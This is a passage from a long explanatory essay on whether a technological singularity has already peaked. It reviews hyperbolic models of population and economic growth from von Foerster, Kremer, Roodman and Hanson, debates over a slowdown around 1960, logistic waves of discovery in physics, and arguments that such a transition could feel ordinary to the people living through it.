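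Bellina and colleagues also doubt that the mathematical singularity means anything. In their model, new milestones come from combining earlier ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of milestones, M. This gives dM/dt = νe^(βM), where ν and β are constants, and the pace follows a hyperbola like Korotayev's. But the pace becomes infinite only if time and milestones vary continuously. When they calculated one milestone at a time, the next two came in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after the supposed singularity of 2058. (With Modis's original dates, they would come in about 2025 and 2045.) They argue that because the model includes no limits, the date at which it breaks down can't show when real limits will slow progress. This is also an objection to Korotayev's inflection point.

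For a test on earlier data, Bellina and colleagues use world population, which has better records. Citing a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, they report that Charlemagne, with figures up to the year 800, would have forecast a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have forecast one only 30 years ahead. Both dates passed without one. When Bellina and colleagues fitted the population curve to data up to 2020, the predicted singularity moved from 2026, the date in the original paper, to 2084. The formula still produced a future date even though population growth had slowed, so a hyperbola can keep giving new dates for a singularity long after growth has peaked.

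## Did world economic growth peak in the 1960s?

The world economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s, so its relative growth rate may well have peaked. Its absolute growth rate has not, because 3 per cent of today's economy is far more than 5 per cent of the 1960 economy. World output is in one way better evidence than a list of milestones, since nobody has to decide which events were important. But it measures innovation only indirectly, because output also grows when there are more workers or when poor countries adopt machines that rich countries have had for decades.

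### A forecast for November 2026

The case for a turning point around 1960 began with population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola, on which each doubling takes half the time left until the population becomes infinite. That date had a margin of error of five and a half years, but the paper's title gave it as Friday, 13 November 2026, which would have been Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday.

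Von Foerster and colleagues argued that a larger human population may grow faster than a small one because people can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. Von Foerster and colleagues predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" unless governments found a way to hold families to about two children. They did not expect famine, because technology had kept pace with population for two millennia.

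The formula gives a world population of 179 billion a year before the date. The actual population in autumn 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

Writers disagree about when population stopped following the curve, and some say 1960. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says it began to lag around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fits a slightly different hyperbola that holds from 1700 until 2000.

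The dates differ partly because population growth began to slow before population fell back to the curve. When the growth rate peaked in 1963, population was growing by 2.3 per cent a year, while the formula required only about 1.5 per cent. Population was therefore running ahead of the curve, and it took about thirty years of slower growth to fall back to it.

### More people, more ideas, more people

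Michael Kremer's 1993 model explains the same pattern by a feedback loop between population and technology. More people come up with more ideas, better technology produces more food from the same land, and families have more children until income per person falls back to subsistence.

Suppose the amount of land is fixed and output is Y = A·L^α, where A is technology, L is the number of people and α is below 1. If output per person stays at subsistence, A must be proportional to L^(1−α). Technology improves at a relative rate of BL, where B is a constant, and so

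L′/L = BL/(1−α)

Doubling the population then doubles its growth rate, so population follows a simple hyperbola over time. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that in Kremer's data up to 1960, the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, so doubling the population slightly more than doubled its growth rate.

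### Did the trend break in 1960?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with Paul Christiano, argued that until about 1960 the world economy had been on course for a singularity in the early twenty-first century. He plotted the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, both on logarithmic scales. From antiquity to the mid-twentieth century, the points lie near a straight line heading for a doubling time of zero, but after that doubling times stop falling.

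Alexander argues that growth stopped accelerating because more wealth no longer led to more people. Families in richer countries chose to have fewer children than they could afford, so new wealth went into machines instead of people. Machines such as tractors can replace many workers but can't invent anything, so the economy kept growing without producing the extra inventors who had made its growth accelerate.

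One reader objected that the graph depends on measuring time back from 2020. On Alexander's axis, the fifty years from 1960 to 2010 take up as much room as the five centuries from 1420 to 1920, because each period starts six times as far from 2020 as it ends. Measured back from 2100, the same fifty years take up about a quarter of that width. When the reader redrew the graph with 2050 or 2100 as the reference year, a straight line passed close to the recent points as well. The reader also noticed that Alexander had left out some medieval and ancient data, including periods when the economy shrank.

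This is a fair complaint about the graph, but the slowdown doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn. Christiano had also plotted growth against the size of the economy, which needs no reference year, and that version shows the same break. The growth rate fell from 5 per cent to 3 per cent whichever axis is used.

### A model with randomness

Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how surprising the slowdown was. His data, in 1990 dollars, run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The early figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income.

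His model is a version of the hyperbola with random shocks:

y′ = sy^(1+B) + δy + shocks

Here y is world output, s reflects how much output people reinvest, and δ is the rate at which productive capacity decays. If B (not Kremer's constant) is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is positive, larger economies tend to grow faster. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises the part of its growth rate that comes from reinvestment by nearly half.

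*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years, for economic output to become infinite, and a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never does, assuming the model is right. Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output merely possible rather than almost certain. He doesn't believe in infinite output, but he thinks the result shows that an economy whose growth increases with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse.

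The model has forecast recent decades poorly. Roodman tested it by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with the output that followed. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than a small fluctuation around a smooth trend. All four values since 1990 were low compared with the forecasts. When he stopped the data in 2000, the median predicted date of infinite output was 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data postponed it by sixteen years. With another economist's estimates of early output, the date was 2022, which has already passed.

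### Growth rates around a peak

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, thinks these errors show that the model is getting worse with time. In an online debate, he added that they look small only because sixty years is a tiny part of twelve thousand. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960. On Roodman's figures, it has doubled between fifteen and sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, so the period the model gets wrong contains about a fifth of those doublings.

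Vinding says that, by De Long's estimates, no earlier run of three doublings of the world economy ended with slower growth than it began with. The three doublings between 600 BCE and 1715, for example, ended with faster growth. He therefore prefers a model in which the growth rate rises to a peak around 1960 and then falls roughly symmetrically as innovations become harder to find. He adds that the economy can still grow by ever larger absolute amounts after its growth rate has peaked.

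The peak is less symmetrical than he suggests. Roodman estimates world output at $741 billion in 1820, which implies that the three doublings before 1960 took about a century. The three since took about sixty years, so the economy is still growing faster than it did three doublings before the peak.

Vinding is right about the absolute additions. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* (2023), Robin Hanson puts the economy's average doubling time at 20 years since 1961 and 24 years since 1980. The table's yearly additions are based on those two averages, so they smooth out recessions, and the growth rate is the same in every decade after 1980.

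| Period | Relative rate per year | Added per year, with output in 1961 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1980 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1980s | 2.9% | 8 |
| 1990s | 2.9% | 11 |
| 2000s | 2.9% | 15 |
| 2010s | 2.9% | 20 |

The amount added to world output each year hardly changed when the growth rate fell around 1980, and it has more than doubled since. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it rose by as much in those nineteen years as in all of prior history. That is an average of 3.7 per cent a year, higher than in the table because he adjusts for differences in prices between countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as China's.

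The absolute rate may still peak soon. It starts to fall when the relative rate, g, declines by more than g² a year. At 3 per cent, that threshold is 0.09 percentage points a year. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-2010s, growth fell by about half that much a year on average. If it kept falling at that pace, the absolute rate would peak in the mid-2030s, when g would be a little over 2 per cent. But most of the decline came before 1980. Growth has been nearly steady since then, and extrapolating that trend gives no date for an absolute peak.

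### What slowed growth down?

World population grew by a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and by about half that in the 2010s, so slower population growth accounts for around one percentage point of the slowdown in world economic growth. Growth in output per person also fell, from roughly 3 per cent a year to 2.

Alexander's explanation doesn't account for this second part. In Kremer's model, the growth of technology depends on the size of the population, not its growth rate. Population has risen from 3.2 billion in 1963 to 8.3 billion, so technology should now be improving about two and a half times as fast as it did then. The end of large families can explain why population stopped accelerating, but something else must have weakened the link between population and technological growth.

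Ideas may have become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded from research spending, but Roodman shows that this alone need not stop growth from accelerating. In his example economy, extra output produces more people, machines and education as well as more research. A parameter φ measures how earlier advances affect later ones, and a negative φ means that each advance makes the next one harder. Growth still explodes unless φ is below about −9, and Bloom and colleagues' American data imply a value of about −3. Harder problems and smaller families therefore explain the slowdown better together than separately. For thousands of years population growth could make up for harder problems, but it no longer did once families became smaller.

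World growth may have been high in the 1960s because older inventions were spreading to countries that lagged behind. Such countries can grow very fast by copying the leaders, as Japan did, but only until they get close. American output per person, by contrast, has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting surge in the 1960s. If catch-up growth does explain the high world figure, adoption peaked in the 1960s and innovation peaked earlier, which would fit Philippon's finding that American productivity growth, in percentage terms, peaked in the 1930s.

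Physical limits are the least convincing explanation for a slowdown that began half a century ago. Vinding points out that electric motors and pumps are already about 90 per cent efficient, so they can't become ten times more efficient. He also cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, meeting it would take solar panels on all the Earth's land in less than 350 years and the Sun's entire output in 1,350. These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but the limits on energy are centuries away. Many technologies could also still improve a lot. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four.

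The slowdown could also be temporary. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that economists have no simple theory of why growth in the leading economies has stayed steady for two centuries. In models where every input responds to output, the economy tends to speed up or collapse, and it grows steadily only if the modeler assumes it does.

### How much innovation is left?

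Hanson expects the lack of people to matter much more in the future. He assumes that the number of innovations per year is proportional to the size of the world economy. If population peaks in about thirty years and then shrinks, the economy will shrink too, and innovation will "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries.

To estimate how much innovation remains, he supposes that the economy keeps doubling every D years until the switch and then halves every H years for ever. A shrinking economy produces only a finite total, even over an infinite future. Hanson asks how long a growing economy of the same starting size would take to produce that total. The two totals are proportional to H and to D(2^(T/D) − 1), and setting them equal gives

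T = D·log₂(1 + H/D)

If women averaged 1.48 children, the population would halve about every 60 years. With D = 23.9, T would then be 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the switch gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The total is 92 years with 1.68 children per woman and 58 years with 1.05.

The date of the switch matters as much as the birth rate. The UN expects population to peak in the mid-2080s, about thirty years later than Hanson does. Using the UN's date would raise his middle estimate to just over a century. His assumption about innovation is also open to doubt. One of his readers thought that innovation had historically caused population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could keep inventors productive in a world with far fewer people.

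If Hanson is right, the absolute rate of innovation did not peak in the 1960s and will peak when the economy does, which he dates to the 2050s. The peak would be broad. Innovation would double in the 24 years before it and halve in the 60 years after it, so it would stay above half its maximum for 84 years.

All this holds only if the economy still needs human workers. Hanson makes an exception for human-level AI that becomes cheap enough to replace the missing workers before the decline has gone too far. The economy and innovation could then keep growing. In 2023 he thought that meeting this deadline would be quite a challenge. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the deadline is still decades away, but even machines that match the best researchers would not meet his condition if they were too expensive to replace most of the workforce.

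### Is 5 per cent a year a singularity?

The 1960s growth rate of 5 per cent a year was about a hundred times the average between 10,000 BCE and 1820, which was 0.05 per cent a year on Roodman's figures. Someone looking back from the year 10,000 might see a narrow spike in the growth rate and call the twentieth century a singularity in roughly the Extropians' sense.

The 1960s growth peak looks much less impressive on the scale of a human life, since an economy growing at 5 per cent a year takes 14 years to double. The rate was also less than three times the average of the previous 140 years, whereas a stricter definition of the singularity might require a tenfold rise. The peak was not brief, either. Growth was already above 5 per cent in the 1950s, and it is now nearly 3 per cent, still more than half its maximum.

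Calling the 1960s the singularity also requires measuring growth as a relative rate, meaning the percentage increase in output each year. The 1960s are a poor candidate by the absolute rate, since the world now adds about four times as much output each year as it did in 1961.

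## Can there be more than one singularity?

The rate of innovation can peak more than once, but only one peak can be the highest. People who talk about several singularities may mean jumps to faster growth, such as the start of farming. They may also mean repeated peaks in one record, such as the three waves of breakthrough patents since 1840, or separate peaks in fields such as physics and computing. A jump to faster growth, such as Max More's surge, is a peak only if growth slows afterwards.

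### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long eras in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant relative rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000), he fitted models of these modes to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most of the estimates come from the economist Brad De Long, who worked out ancient output from ancient population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates, ten thousand people in about two million BC and half a million in about 750,000 BC. These imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years, close to what his models give for the whole hunting era.

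His simpler model adds up four exponential curves. A new kind of economy starts out tiny, grows at its own fast rate inside the old one and eventually outweighs it. The model he prefers combines three exponentials with a formula that allows each changeover to be sudden or gradual:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy, y is the new one and a is a constant. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, C equals whichever of x and y is bigger, so growth switches abruptly to the new rate. If a is close to zero, the changeover takes a very long time. Economists call this a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") formula.

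| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two models are similar for hunting and farming but differ for industry. The sum of four exponentials includes an extra mode to bridge the slow change from farming to industry, which Hanson found hard to interpret. The CES model instead makes the change itself slow, with the parameter *a* at 0.094, compared with 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Both models have average errors of less than 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a simple hyperbola, but each has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has only two or three.

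Hanson tentatively suggests that science distinguishes the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. A fast new mode could therefore have been growing inside the old economy long before it affected the economy's overall growth.

### How fast would the next mode be?

Hanson assumed that a further mode would accelerate growth about as much as earlier ones had. In the CES model, each mode doubled 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before it, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The sum of four exponentials gives a range from under three weeks to four years, because it starts from a doubling time of 15 years and includes two milder accelerations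 since 1730.

The versions of the work give different figures, mostly for this reason. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an announcement on the Extropians' mailing list, puts the next doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 version gives it in weeks, and the abstract of the December version (Hanson, 2000) gives it in days. These last two are compatible, since 1.3 weeks is about nine days. Hanson posted a revision to the list in March 2000 under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) and said that he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century.

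Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler model, the sum of four, then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES model predicted 22-fold. Both models, however, imply faster growth than the world has had since 2000. At the midpoint of a changeover, the CES formula makes the growth rate the average of the old and new rates, which for 2020 is about 5.5 per cent a year, but the world economy grew by only about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s. The sum of four's 15-year doubling time, or about 4.6 per cent a year, is also too fast.

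Even if Hanson is right about the modes, none of the past jumps was a peak. During a mode the relative rate is flat and the absolute rate keeps rising, and during a changeover both rise. Only the acceleration, the speed at which the relative rate rises, peaks during a changeover. In the CES formula, the relative rate climbs from its old value to its new one along a logistic curve. With Hanson's numbers, the middle 80 per cent of that climb took about 2,400 years for farming and takes about 430 years for industry, from 1806 to 2234.

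The peak would come when the last mode reached its limits. Hanson thought this would probably happen within a few decades of the next jump. In forty years, even a mode that doubled only every two years would double twenty times, more than any human mode has so far.

### Steps or a smooth climb?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone knows enough about ancient growth to describe its shape. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he traced the population figures behind such models. As far as he could tell, the figures Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also used data up to 1700 to test whether the growth rate rose with population. Assuming the growth rate was proportional to population raised to some power, he found that the power could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. A power of zero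 means exponential growth and a positive power means faster-than-exponential growth, so the data are consistent with both.

He mainly criticized the smooth hyperbola, and concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. But his doubts apply to Hanson's steps too. He thinks that if growth was not hyperbolic, it most likely varied irregularly within each era, up to a rough limit on how fast societies of that kind could grow.

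Paul Christiano, who favours smooth acceleration with random fluctuations, accepted much of this and showed how much depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase and no longer provides evidence of acceleration.

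The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to believe when the data are this poor. Christiano prefers the smooth model because it has fewer parameters and because growth after 1500, when the records are best, doesn't look like a switch between exponentials. Garfinkel answers that those records are poor too, and that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grow by different means. Nomadic foragers, for example, can't build up herds and equipment as farmers can.

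The case for a real jump is stronger for farming than for industry. Christiano grants that if food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, total growth can change abruptly once the amount they grow becomes large. Historians have proposed many causes of industrialisation, including trade, coal, education and organised research. If these changed at different times, their combined effect would be gradual. Garfinkel thinks these changes may have triggered one another, which would put them closer together in time.

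*Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) plots the economy's doubling time against its size, both on logarithmic scales, and finds the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend. AI Impacts calls this a "very crude analysis" and offers no considered view. By contrast, the economy in 1820 was somewhat larger than Roodman's model predicted. The two results are compatible, because a burst of growth that looks large from one decade to the next can be small on a graph covering thousands of years.

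At a coarse enough scale, stepwise growth looks like hyperbolic growth. Suppose every growth mode lasts nine doublings and the next is about 150 times as fast. The mode after industry would double every 2.3 weeks and last five months, the next would last a day, and the one after that under ten minutes. The jumps would get closer and closer together as they approached a fixed date, as on a hyperbola. Hanson considered an infinite series of modes unreasonable and argued only for one more.

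### Did the singularity end in 1918?

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, thinks the singularity is already over. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says it had ended by the close of 1918. He finds all the usual signs of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, distance mattered far less, and people's ways of living and thinking changed profoundly. Markets and bureaucracies became vast systems for processing information and kept expanding, although Shalizi does not consider them intelligent.

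This is a good reply to anyone who defines a singularity as a profound and disorienting change, whether or not people noticed it at the time. It does not show that progress peaked. Huebner's fitted peak of 1873 falls within Shalizi's period, but percentage growth in American productivity and world output peaked later.

The date of 1918 is also open to question. De Long, whose output figures Hanson used, takes up Shalizi's idea in *As Cosma Shalizi says the singularity* and divides the change since 1750 into two stages. Until 1870 the Industrial Revolution opened up new possibilities, and from 1870 to 2010 the world settled into the patterns it is likely to follow. If he is right, much of the transformation took place after Shalizi's singularity had ended.

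Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) adds fire, agriculture and writing to the list of past singularities. Hanson's models have a jump for agriculture but none for fire or writing. The lack of a jump for fire proves little, since two population estimates could hardly reveal one. Writing may have changed how people lived and thought without much changing the growth rate of the world economy. The number of past singularities therefore depends on whether one counts new ways of life or changes in growth.

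### When do two waves make two peaks?

Suppose technology advances in two equal waves, each following a logistic curve. If the waves are close together, their combined absolute rate has one peak instead of two.

The rate of each wave is a bell curve. Measure time in the wave's own scale unit, 1/r, where r is its early growth rate, and let p be the share of the wave that is complete. The rate is then p(1 − p), and differentiating it twice gives

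p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²)

This is zero when p is about 0.21 or 0.79. The bell bends downwards between those values and upwards outside them. Halfway between the two waves, the total dips only if both bells bend upwards, which requires the earlier wave to be more than 79 per cent complete and the later one less than 21 per cent.

A logistic curve takes ln(0.79/0.21), or about 1.32 units, to get from its midpoint to 79 per cent. The midpoints must therefore be more than 2.63 units apart. Each wave takes 4.39 units to go from 10 to 90 per cent, so the minimum spacing is about 60 per cent of that time.

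If each wave takes 50 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the minimum spacing is 30 years. In the table, the earlier wave has its midpoint in 1950.

| Midpoint of later wave | Number of peaks | Depth of the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | One, in mid-1962 | None |
| 1990 | Two, in about 1953 and 1987 | 11 per cent |
| 2010 | Two, in about 1950 and 2010 | 51 per cent |

An 11 per cent dip would be hard to find in a noisy count of inventions. Researchers usually smooth such counts, as Huebner did with ten-year averages, and smoothing can remove a peak. In this example, the waves are centred in 1950 and 1990 and their peaks are about 34 years apart, so a moving average with a window at least that long merges them. Researchers using the same data could therefore report two singularities with a ten-year average but only one with a forty-year average.

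Unequal waves have to be further apart to form separate peaks. If the later wave is ten times as large but takes just as long, the minimum spacing rises from 30 years to about 63. If the waves are closer than that, the earlier one is only a shoulder on the rise to the later peak. A large future wave could therefore hide a present one from later historians, who would see steady acceleration where people today see a peak and a slowdown.

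The breakthrough patents that Kelly and colleagues identified peaked in the 1880s and again around 1930, about 45 years apart. If the two waves were equal logistic curves, each would have to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of its total in less than 75 years for the peaks to remain separate. The same condition determines whether the chain of S-curves that Kurzweil and Modis argued about slows down between technologies.

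### Did physics peak in 1925?

David LePoire, an environmental analyst, applied logistic curves to the history of fundamental physics. In *Application of logistic analysis to the history of physics* (LePoire, 2005), he sorted important discoveries into twelve subfields and the subfields into six stages. He found that each stage started slowly, sped up and then slowed down. *Finishing Physics* (LePoire, 2017) gives the figures for the five completed stages.

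| Stage | Midpoint | Years from 20 to 80 per cent | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical gravity, mechanics, optics | 1667 | 145 | 102 |
| Thermodynamics, electrodynamics | 1821 | 117 | 132 |
| Atomic physics, special relativity | 1897 | 50.5 | 64 |
| General relativity, nuclear physics, quantum mechanics | 1925 | 19 | 160 |
| High-energy physics | 1962 | 38 | 139 |

Stages became shorter until the 1920s, and then high-energy physics took twice as long as the stage before it. LePoire chose 1925 as the centre of the curve because the stage around that date was the shortest. He assumed that every stage contributes equally to physics and that the curve is symmetrical, so three stages before 1925 imply three after it: high-energy physics, string physics and one that nobody has identified yet. On these assumptions, string physics will be half complete in 2030, and the last stage will be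 80 per cent complete in 2260.

These forecasts are only as reliable as the assumption of symmetry, but the peak itself can be checked without giving each stage equal weight. This involves modelling each completed stage as a logistic curve, with the midpoint, duration and number of discoveries in the table, and adding the five curves together. The total rises to about seven discoveries a year in the mid-1920s, falls to about three by 1950 and stays almost level through the 1950s. High-energy physics adds only a shoulder to the combined curve, even though its midpoint comes 37 years after the peak, so the five waves of physics produce a single peak.

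The list of discoveries is the weak point, as it was for Huebner and Modis. Science 2.0's *When will physics be done* acknowledges that the results depend on how one selects and sorts the discoveries and on counting them all equally. The analysis also does not try to separate out influences such as funding, or offer a mechanism. The list may favor the 1920s because historians found that decade a better story than the ones that followed.

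LePoire sees the same pattern of small S-curves inside a large one in the history of life. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes three phases, which began roughly five billion, five million and five thousand years ago and stored information in genes, brains and writing, respectively. Each phase contains about six transitions, each about a third as long as the one before. One could count one large transition, three phases or about eighteen smaller transitions, depending on the scale.

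Even if physics peaked around 1925, other fields may not have. Electronic computing had not yet begun, and disruptive work in AI has increased since 2014. Any peak for technology as a whole would depend on how much weight each field gets, as with the capabilities Drexler proposed tracking. The possibility of several singularities has also come up in the debate over Kurzweil's forecast. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin lists among the contributions to that debate a 2011 paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, whose title includes the question of how many singularities are near.

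### Which peak comes only once?

Sandberg notes that people are unclear about whether a singularity matters because it is an event or because it is unique in history. If innovation comes in several waves, every peak is an event, but no one can be sure which one is uniquely the highest while a higher one might still follow.

The relative growth rate of the world economy peaked in the 1960s. If the economy ever doubled every 2.3 weeks, that rate would be about 300 times what it was then. Future historians would find the 1960s peak no more notable than historians now find a good decade in the Middle Ages.

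Knowing how much there is to discover would not rule out a later, higher peak either. Suppose people learned that they had already discovered 90 per cent of everything knowable. The last tenth might take a thousand years, but if machines found it all in one year, that year would be the fastest in history. Only a limit on the rate of innovation itself, or the end of innovation, could rule out such a year.

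For a claim that the singularity took place in 1873, 1925 or 1963, records can confirm that some rate fell afterwards, but not that it will never exceed that peak. Until invention stops for good, the most anyone can say is that a peak is the highest so far in a particular quantity, such as discoveries in physics per year or the percentage growth of world output.

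## Why might a singularity seem ordinary to people living through it?

People judge the pace of change against what they are used to, so the fastest years in history might feel much like the years before them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further and calls the technological singularity an illusion. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he posted on his blog The Technium in 2006 and again in 2026, he argues that the singularity will always seem about to happen, even after the real shift has passed. He reasons that exponential growth always looks steepest at the present, and that people inside a great transition cannot see it.

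### Is the steep part always now?

If technology doubles every ten years and today's level is 100, the level was about 3 fifty years ago and will be 3,200 fifty years from now. On a graph, the past looks flat and the future looks vertical. But someone who drew the graph fifty years ago, setting the level at that time to 100, would have seen the same curve. At both times, technology had advanced as much in the previous ten years as in all earlier history.

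The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026). He thinks it is a very bad idea to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence of being at one, because people feel that way throughout exponential growth.

This is true only if the doubling time never changes. The table shows the latest decade's progress divided by the previous decade's for three kinds of growth.

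| Growth curve | Date | Latest decade ÷ previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Any | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 40 years before the infinite date | 1.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 20 years before | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 years before | 3 |
| Logistic, doubling every 10 years at first | 40 years before the peak | 1.9 |
| Logistic | At the peak | 1.25 |
| Logistic | 40 years after the peak | 0.6 |

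If progress follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in u years, the ratio of the latest decade's progress to the previous decade's is 1 + 20/u. This ratio rises as u shrinks, so people could see from their own past that progress was speeding up more and more. On a logistic curve, the ratio falls over time and drops below 1 about ten years after the peak. At the peak, the latest decade still has 25% more progress than the one before, so people would see a record decade and no sign that the rate of progress was about to fall.

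The economy has not grown at a constant rate over the long run either. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but at the average pace between 10,000 BCE and 1820, doubling took about 1,400 years, so half a century of growth added only about 2.5 per cent. Most people in history therefore did not see rapid recent growth that could mislead them.

Kelly limits his claim to exponential growth, but his main example is Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which, as Korotayev showed, follow a hyperbola with a fixed singularity date. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart to the present, which made the singularity seem to be happening right then. Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin, who in fact died in 1790, would have found the same thing in 1800. But on Modis's list, the latest gap that anyone could have measured in 1800 was the 316 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution,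 while the latest in 2006 was 45 years. Franklin's chart would have matched Drum's only if he had picked other events, more of them recent. The match would then come from the choice of milestones, and growth itself need not look the same from every date.

### Can people see a transition from inside?

Kelly also argues that people cannot notice society moving to a new level of organisation, just as a neuron cannot notice the mind it belongs to. He says nobody around a campfire 100,000 years ago could have announced that they were talking, because people acquired language in steps too small to notice. He expects the next hundred years to feel ordinary for the same reason, until people slowly realise that they have had new tools for some time.

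Nobody can check what the first speakers noticed. Kelly's argument also undermines itself, because he says the coming shift is real, but he cannot know this if nobody can perceive such a shift from inside. It fits badly with his argument about the curve, too, since no shift takes place at all if every date on the curve is alike.

Some people have recognised a transition while they were in it. *Peri-Singular* (2026), by the writer Mark Pesce, recalls how players of the board game Go reacted after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Lee later gave up the game, saying his reason for playing had vanished. Kim Chae-young, another leading player, said she needed time to abandon everything she had learned. Pesce reports a similar sense of loss among programmers in 2026. These people knew what was happening because a machine had overtaken them at something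 they had practised for most of their lives.

Time away also makes the change easier to notice. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark lists how he has used AI since 2023, when it checked his work for typos. By 2026 it was doing weeks of his research in minutes, but no single step on the list looks like a break. He did notice a break at work when he returned to Anthropic from about three months of paternity leave and found that some colleagues no longer wrote any code themselves. Like the characters in Vinge's novel who sit out the singularity in suspended animation, he had missed the steps in between, rather than risen to a new level of organisation.

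A transition that looks sudden in hindsight can also be slow for those living through it. Pesce's example is the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, which looks almost instantaneous in the rocks but took at least tens of thousands of years. He also expected a long run-up to the singularity. When Pesce said so over dinner in the late 1990s, Vinge roared that he was a "gradualist". The peak definition allows for a slow transition, since the fast part of a logistic curve can easily last longer than a human life.

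### Judging machines on a human scale

Steady progress can also seem like no progress and then like a jump. Yudkowsky has argued this about AI, and Sandberg turned the argument into a small model. Human ability stays constant, while machine ability grows by the same amount every year, as a + bt. People are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so the ability they perceive is closer to e^(a+bt). (Sandberg calls this curve concave, but an exponential is convex.)

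Suppose human ability is 100, and machines start at zero and gain 2 points a year. Suppose also that each 10-point gain multiplies perceived ability by e, or about 2.7.

| Year | Machine ability | Perceived ability, as a share of human ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005% |
| 25 | 50 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 80 | 14% |
| 45 | 90 | 37% |
| 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 55 | 110 | 272% |

After 25 years the machines would be halfway to human ability, but people would say the machines had made no progress. Thirty years later, they would say the machines had quickly surpassed humans. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer, "Yes, but only briefly," to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

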